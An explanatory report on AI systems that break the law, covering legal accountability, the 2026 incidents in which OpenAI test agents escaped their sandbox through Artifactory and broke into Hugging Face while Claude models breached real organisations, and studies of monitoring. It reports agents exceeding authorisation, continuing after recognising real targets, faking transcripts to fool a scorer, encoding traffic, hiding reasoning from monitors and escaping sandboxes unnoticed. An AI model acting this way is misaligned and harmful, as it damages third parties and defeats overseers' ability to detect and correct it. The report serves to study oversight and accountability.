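# How an AI system that breaks the law would be detected, constrained and penalised

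## What it means for an AI system to break the law

In everyday usage, an AI system breaks the law when it does something that would be an offence if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer or rigging a market. The main case so far is hacking, which means getting into a computer or network without the owner's permission. Hacking by AI was hypothetical until 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). The phrase "breaks the law" is still shorthand, and most of the difficulty in the subject arises because no prosecutor can charge an AI system with an offence.

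A *model* is a trained AI program. Its *weights* are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of that file can run the model. Developers also save *checkpoints*, which are versions of the weights from various points in training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation, and many instances can run at once. An *agent* is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can act on computers over many steps. Developers usually test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from affecting outside systems, but an agent doing real work generally needs some access to the real internet. The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* puts it into service and the *user* gives it tasks, though one company can fill all three roles.

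Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares an ordinary language model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which takes actions towards a goal with little human oversight. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting with $100,000. The instruction sets a goal without specifying the means, so on its face it does not rule out illegal ones.

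In a hypothetical case, a consultancy owes a client a market report by Friday, and one table is missing. A partner tells an AI agent to finish the report. The consultancy rents the agent from a software company, which built it on a large developer's model. The agent works out that the missing figures are in a file on another firm's server, gets past the login and copies the file. It completes the table, and the report looks fine. Nobody at the consultancy, the software company or the developer told the agent to break in, or explicitly told it not to.

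### The act and the guilty mind

If the partner had broken into the server by hand, a prosecutor would have had to prove two things. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, lists them as a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a *guilty mind* (*mens rea*), which is a culpable mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Knowledge here usually means knowledge of the facts, so someone who has never heard of the burglary statute can still be guilty of burglary. Recklessness means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it.

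The act is the easier half to establish. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and the agent plainly gained access without authorisation. More generally, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents that take consequential actions in the world "will behaviorally either comply with or violate law", whatever their legal status.

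Only a *legal person* can commit an offence. A legal person is an entity, human or not, that can hold rights and duties, sue, and be sued or prosecuted. Companies are legal persons, and courts convict them every year of manslaughter, bribery and environmental crimes, as Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI systems as objects, which have neither rights nor duties. Dogs are also objects in law, so the victim of a dog bite sues the owner.

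Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, according to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, so any liability has to fall on a person or company. A court therefore asks what the relevant human knew or risked, even if the system's own log makes its actions look purposeful. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors. The system has learned that false statements bring in more agreements, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to induce someone to sign. But the company did not know of any particular statement, and it may not have foreseen the risk, or may have had good reason to think it was tiny. In that case there is no criminal liability, even though investors relied on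 false statements when they signed.

The server break-in is a similar case. The agent performed the act, but a court can examine only the state of mind of people who thought they were getting a report. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call it a paradox that AI systems act with so much independence yet lack legal personhood. The result may be an *accountability gap*, a harm for which existing rules hold no person or company responsible. The Law Commission is cautious about how often this will happen, and notes that plenty of harm done by humans leaves nobody liable either. A gap calls for reform only where the usual reasons for imposing liability apply but existing rules don't impose it.

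*Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2019) concluded that responsibility must stay with the humans who design, develop and deploy AI. Some American legislatures have since enacted part of this position by denying AI legal personhood. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, on a list that also includes land, weather and plants. Idaho and North Dakota had passed similar laws before Utah, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures with such laws or bills. The sponsor in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", whereas the Washington State bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights and included AI as one item on a list borrowed from elsewhere.

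It is disputed whether lawmakers should make AI systems punishable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this would require legal personhood and rejects the idea as impractical. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal to give agents legal duties but no rights.

### Where an order can land

Suppose the break-in comes to light on Monday and somebody wants to act against "the AI". The phrase covers several things.

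Stopping an instance ends only one job, and the instance that broke the law has probably already stopped running because its job is over. Other instances of the same model are still running, and any of them might do the same in the same situation.

To the consultancy, the agent is the model together with its browser, accounts, stored passwords and budget. Revoking the passwords and closing the accounts removes the means of another break-in, whichever instance is running, but does not affect the same model connected to another customer's tools.

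All these instances share the same weights, so changing the weights file affects every instance that runs from it. This approach is limited because files are easy to copy. A developer will normally have checkpoints and back-ups, and if it has published the weights, strangers have copies too.

A court can charge, sue or fine only the people and companies involved with an AI system. The Law Commission's list of them includes whoever gathered the training data, the developer, the company that adjusted the model for a particular job, the software firm that built a product around it, the seller and the user. They may all be in different countries.

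Establishing who did what is much harder when several AI systems work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody will claim the instance that approved the connection.

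Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each act to a human who might be held responsible for it. This requires good records and a way to deal with users and developers who fear liability and would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. "Thick" identification singles out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with its own goals. It is necessary only for penalising AI systems directly, since a penalty that falls on the wrong system will not deter the right one. The question of which AI agent acted may not always have an answer. The assistant and its seventeen copies share one set of weights but have different tasks and memories, so they could count as one offender or as eighteen.

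### The measures

The possible responses differ mainly in how much of the system they reach.

| Measure | What it involves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stopping an instance, an agent or a whole service, for a while or for good | The weights, which anyone who holds them can run again |
| Throttling | Limiting how much or how fast the system can send, receive or act, without stopping it | The behaviour, at a slower pace |
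| Deletion | Destroying the weights | Any copy or checkpoint that nobody found |
| Retraining | Training the model further so that it stops behaving that way | Older checkpoints, and perhaps traces of the behaviour |
| Fines, damages or charges | Proceedings against a person or company | The system, unless its owners decide to change it |

In the example, throttling the agent's data tightly might still let it read web pages but make copying a large file so slow that someone has time to notice. Deletion can be voluntary or required by a *deletion order*, an official order to destroy a model or algorithm. US lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

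A single law can combine measures against the company with measures against the machine. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that forbids certain chatbot behaviour towards children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists monetary damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data among the possible penalties, though destroying data might not include destroying the model's weights. The state's attorney general would bring the case against the developer, so the chatbot could be shut down without being a party to the case.

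### Precaution and punishment

Switching the agent off takes the same steps whether the software company does it as a precaution or as a punishment, but the two have different requirements. A precaution is meant to prevent another break-in, so it requires only evidence of danger, just as a regulator can recall cars with bad brakes without accusing the cars of anything. Punishment requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, whoever imposes it must intend it as a burden, and it must express condemnation. A parking ticket may express no condemnation, which is why philosophers class it as a mere penalty.

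Courts have long heard cases against objects without holding the objects responsible. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, from 1828, and a 1941 case against eleven and a quarter dozen packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. This kind of case allows a court to condemn or take possession of goods when their owner is absent or unknown. There is no obvious reason it could not be brought against a file of model weights. Medieval Europeans sometimes went further and treated an object or animal that had caused harm as a subject of the law, on the theory that it contained an evil spirit.

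Section 57 of the Sentencing Act 2020 gives a fairly standard list of the purposes of punishment in England and Wales. A court sentencing an adult must consider the punishment of offenders, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, the protection of the public, and reparation to the people the offence affected. The Open University's *Purposes of punishment* calls these retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation, incapacitation and reparation. Retribution rests on desert, the idea that wrongdoers ought to get what their wrongs merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* classes deterrence, incapacitation and reform separately, as consequentialist accounts, which justify punishment by its results.

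Some aims of punishment apply to an AI agent better than others. *Incapacitation*, which means preventing further offences by removing the ability to commit them, works at least as well on software as on people, though it is hard to distinguish from ordinary precaution. Retraining is a rough counterpart to reform, but it does not require remorse. Compensation has to come from a person or company, because an object cannot own money.

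Deterrence depends on whom the penalty is meant to deter. Companies can read a statute and change their products, but whether a penalty would change an AI agent's behaviour needs to be tested experimentally. Arbel and colleagues expect that competent agents would refrain from anything that, on balance, sets back their goals, whether or not the agents are conscious.

It is hard to justify punishing an AI system on the grounds of desert, because desert requires someone to blame. Granting the system legal personality would not be enough to make it punishable in practice. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the Law Commission as noting that someone would still have to devise a mechanism for sanctioning it.

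### The questions in order

The invented break-in raises these questions, roughly in the order in which the people involved would meet them.

1. Who notices? The firm may spot an odd login. The consultancy sees only a finished report. The software company may run a *monitor*, which is software, often another model, that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises alerts. Even then, someone has to work out that the intruder was an AI agent, and whose.
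2. Who stops it? The consultancy can cancel the task, the software company can suspend the agent, and the developer can cut off access to the model. If the weights are public, a stranger can run them whatever the other three do.
3. What happens to the system afterwards? Its owners might put it back to work unchanged, throttle it, retrain it or destroy it, and an authority might order them to.
4. Who pays? The firm has an investigation to fund and may have lost a trade secret. It could look to the consultancy, which set the task, or to the companies that built and supplied the agent. A prosecutor, separately, would want to know whether any human at the three companies had a guilty mind.
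5. Who decides all this? It could be a judge, a regulator or the developer's own staff. It could also be another AI system, which would be able to read the agent's logs far faster than any of them.

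## How the hacking incidents of 2026 were found and stopped

The best-documented break-in by AI agents was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Both companies later published timelines, partly accurate to the minute, that show who noticed what and how long they took to act.

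The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it was connected to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and supplies them to agents. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and broke into Hugging Face by combining logins left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

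Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find material about the test.

### The early warnings

The behaviour behind the break-in appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training its research models. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but others found the note and began leaving their own. The next day another agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with a login that somebody had exposed online.

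On 26 May, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet for the first time. The same day, other agents with restricted web access used exposed logins to strangers' accounts to write to Hugging Face's site. This happened more than six weeks before the July break-in that made the news, and OpenAI has found no evidence that it was part of that break-in.

An internal team at OpenAI saw part of this around 26 May, when it observed an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access, but the agents carried on. When OpenAI opened a security incident in July, the leaders handling it did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

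The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory the day before. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

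That was two weeks before the break-in, and the responders had already identified the right evaluation and the right weak point. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Scanning a network looks normal during a hacking test, so the alert may have seemed to describe a test going to plan. The detector worked on 27 June, so a better one would not have helped much.

The agents kept going for another week, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity brought Artifactory down. This time the staff acted, and on 5 July they found an administrator account that nobody had authorised and add-ons that let the agents run commands. They took Artifactory offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by the early hours of 6 July. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. The staff reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

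Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board that used a different feature of Artifactory. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was up, and it thinks that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. If so, the model would have kept this habit after the first board was cleared, because training had changed its weights.

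### The break-in

Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, according to their summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, when the agents were setting up a base on a server rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. It lists 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

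The hacking peaked on a Saturday, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users. In under thirteen hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half of them. Reports of the incident give both durations, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its own wording on this point.

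The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected many of the company's passwords and keys. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had opened was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related test. The agents could have changed the company's source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it had released.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the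 attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on for the sake of the goal. Others refused, but this did not stop the rest. One of those that refused wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part.

Around the start of 12 July, before anybody at either company intervened, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. This slowed the attack, but the investigators do not know why the runs ended. The drop in activity that day is therefore poor evidence that Hugging Face's defences were working by then.

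### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security signals that matter. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits this system with detecting the compromise from several signals taken together.

Later accounts are less flattering. According to noze, several layers of the company's security software produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave the alerts the priority they deserved, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the software did connect the signals but then failed to alert the staff on call. In both accounts, the evidence was there before a person acted on it.

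It probably also mattered that the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, and one of the improvements it announced afterwards is that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The log of actions stops on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access then. techtrenches.dev instead dates the containment to 16 July, the day of the public announcement.

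Cutting the agents off was easier than working out what they had done. While ending the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the server the agents had used as a base. There were too many events for people to read, so the staff used AI for this too. They first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the material was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on their own machines, and by their account finished in hours what would usually take days.

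The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the analysts could read the rest only after they had reproduced the encoding. A victim with less expertise might have learned much less about what happened.

By 16 July Hugging Face had stopped the intruder, described its behaviour in some detail and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but not which model was behind it or whose model it was. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and a model with public weights. It did not mention the actual source, which was a developer's own test.

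### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI read the announcement too. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The agents had meanwhile been working their way into OpenAI's own research network. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Over the next five and a half hours, agents took administrator control of a group of research machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its test problem at 17:34. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

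Some of the agents involved that day ran on a different unreleased model. They had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Stopping the first model on 13 July would not have prevented this unless somebody had also found and removed the keys and code it left behind.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used as message boards. The files they preserved included logins for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes this as the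 moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, and an outside storage account that OpenAI's responders had just traced. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the activity on 19 July, but it gives OpenAI too much credit for uncovering the Hugging Face break-in. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own machines, which the technical report treats as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, tracing the break-in to OpenAI might have depended on Hugging Face following up the server name in its logs. Nine days passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's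 production systems and the discovery that they were OpenAI's, by which time the attack had been over for a week.

### Shutting the model down

OpenAI first restricted the runs and then the model itself. On 20 July, after stopping the active runs, it blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut off the research sandboxes' outbound network access and removed Artifactory from them. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job that used the research model or its close relatives, and they had locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and inference (running a trained model to get output) for the research model and models derived from it.

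On 29 July the company found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down too. This was ten days after the alert and six days after the family was supposedly off. The first sweep may have missed the checkpoint because it had little traffic. An outside authority would have more trouble finding such a checkpoint, since the company owned all the machines involved and had every reason to look hard.

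OpenAI kept the model's weights but moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, encrypted them and removed copies from their original locations, so that even its own researchers could no longer use the model. This is suspension as defined in the earlier table, and OpenAI could reverse it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues estimate powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, stayed on sale with its normal safeguards, and the investigators used it to read the transcripts.

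Other models were affected too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. By late August, some research was slowly resuming under tighter controls, including new rules on who can stop a run, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

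Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It could do all this without knowing who the attacker was. Only OpenAI could do anything about the agents themselves, but it did nothing about them during the attack because it did not know the attack was happening.

### Anthropic's search of its old records

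On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs on the first day and immediately stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so the company took at least twelve weeks to notice it.

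In all three incidents Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player breaks into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Claude reached real organisations through an open connection, without having to break out of the environment, and at first treated them as part of the exercise.

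Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The model got into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but kept going.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet it was using were real. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about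 an hour.

In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise, so it stopped. This is the only one of the three incidents in which the model stopped for that reason, though Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything. The techniques were basic, such as guessing weak passwords, so the organisations may have had weaker security than Hugging Face. They would probably never have learned of the break-ins if Anthropic had not told them, and Anthropic looked for the break-ins only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure.

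Anthropic had held the evidence since the spring, in transcripts that recorded what the model did and wrote in every run. It accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and thinks that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found the incidents in about two days.

Six runs in 141,006 is roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer can expect a few such cases in every 100,000 test runs. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because these runs were hacking exercises with the usual misuse safeguards turned off.

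### Comparing the cases

Meta and Google disclosed break-ins, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Dubach reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's review also found that its models had got into a few outside accounts during other evaluations.

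The table below sets out the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The times run from the start of the activity to the first sign that a person or security tool had detected it.

| Case | Who or what noticed | After how long | What was stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access at OpenAI, May | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first note | Nothing |
| Agents as administrators of Artifactory, 26 June | OpenAI's security tool | One day | Nothing at first; Artifactory went offline on 5 July, after a crash, and testing resumed on 7 July |
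| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | At most two and a half days | The agents' access to Hugging Face; the agents themselves kept running |
| Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, from 9 July | OpenAI's security tool | Ten days | The test runs within six hours, the model family over the next ten days |
| Three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest in April | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | At least twelve weeks for the earliest | All of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, long after the earliest attack had ended |

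The fastest detection, on 26 and 27 June, led to no action for more than a week. The break-in at Hugging Face ended sooner, even though the company had no control over the agents and didn't know whose they were. Hugging Face had an obvious reason to act because its own machines were under attack. OpenAI's staff in June were looking at a test that was doing no visible harm, and stopping it would have had drawbacks.

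Neither developer caught its agents by watching what they did to outsiders. OpenAI's alerts concerned its own network, and Anthropic learned of the activity from old files. OpenAI believes that the monitors it has since installed would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it made that judgement with hindsight.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly all of this account comes from the companies involved, which had reputations to protect. OpenAI also faced possible legal trouble. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the account than for others.

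The evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in is very strong. OpenAI and Hugging Face had different interests and investigated separately, yet their evidence matched on the stolen credentials, the outside storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI also admitted the link even though doing so hurt the company. The evidence that the intrusion ended on 13 July is similarly strong, because the end appears in both Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts.

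The account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because the May observation, the decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July all took place inside the company. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked key findings, but it had been retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses how narrowly OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and limited the work to seven agreed questions, none of which concerned OpenAI's response. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a description of the terms. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except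 where they say otherwise.

No outsider has publicly examined why the staff on call let the run continue. OpenAI itself has been inconsistent about whether it should have responded sooner. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary it published the same day says they "should have".

The agents' own records are also incomplete, and some were faked. Many agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied. All of these were small, obvious trials, but better fakes would have been harder to spot. Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had administrator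 access to the machines that held it, so the investigators cannot rule out that agents altered some messages, though they think it unlikely.

The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch them lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if they had lied.

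Early accounts were also partly wrong. Hugging Face revised its description of the datasets and of the intrusion's length. OpenAI first said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had already found a way to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Anyone assigning blame or choosing a remedy in July would have had the motive partly wrong.

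It is hard to tell from these reports how often such break-ins happen, because a case is recorded only if somebody detects it, traces it to a model and decides to publish. Two of the victims in the Anthropic incidents had noticed nothing, and Hugging Face noticed a great deal but could not identify its attacker. If an agent ran on public weights, no developer would have transcripts to search.

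## Tests of monitoring and of tracing an attack to an AI system

Hugging Face worked out within days that its intruder was an AI agent, but could not identify the operator until OpenAI got in touch. Catching an agent takes at least four steps: noticing the intrusion, recognising that an agent carried it out, tracing the agent to whoever was running it, and tying the act to a particular model and run. Nearly all published tests concern the first step, usually from the developer's position, where investigators already know whose agent it is.

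### What monitors catch

A developer can see more than a victim because it has the agent's full list of actions and usually its written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Developers typically run an AI monitor alongside ordinary network security, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says many of the techniques are new and their efficacy and limits are "poorly understood".

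After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI assessed how two of its monitors would have performed. It concluded that the reasoning monitor it now runs would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The second monitor was auto-review, a model OpenAI offers to customers of Codex, its coding product. Auto-review checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

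Both tests favoured the monitors, because by August OpenAI's staff knew what this attack looked like and which runs contained it. The company acknowledges that it improved its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", and the live monitor probably benefited from the same knowledge. A fairer test would freeze the monitor and then try it on incidents its makers had never seen. Testing only on runs known to be bad also cannot measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, and OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate for either monitor.

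An alert also has to lead to action, and the correct alert of 27 June led to none. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

A monitor also has to be running to detect anything. OpenAI had focused its reasoning monitors on internal coding, so the research runs got less attention. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all internal use of agents and could be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended monitoring to evaluations, training environments and most internal agent use.

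Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims, including whether its monitors cover every internal use and would detect a rogue agent. They also want evidence that the monitors can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own internal models. Apollo Research, the evaluation group behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

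凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The 45% is also not exactly the monitor's miss rate, because some of the other attempts may have failed rather than been caught. The institute used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

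Reading the reasoning as well should help, but models now need to write less of it down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once told about a monitor.

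Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected. They still consider monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. That includes a break-in lasting several days, like the one at Hugging Face, but may not include an agent using one stolen password once.

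A monitor's score also depends on how well the attacks are prepared. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) summarises another study by the institute, in which the same monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in a standard test and 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better. Neither figure alone describes the monitor's accuracy.

### False alarms

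Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six contained break-ins. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. It would probably catch all six break-ins, but it would also flag about 1,410 good runs, so only about one in 240 alerts would be right.

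The proportion is very different where misbehaviour is common. The UK AISI ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, the same imaginary monitor would be right about 96% of the time.

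| Runs monitored | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs, 6 of them bad | 5.94 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| The same runs, with a second monitor checking each alert | 5.88 | 14.1 | 29% |
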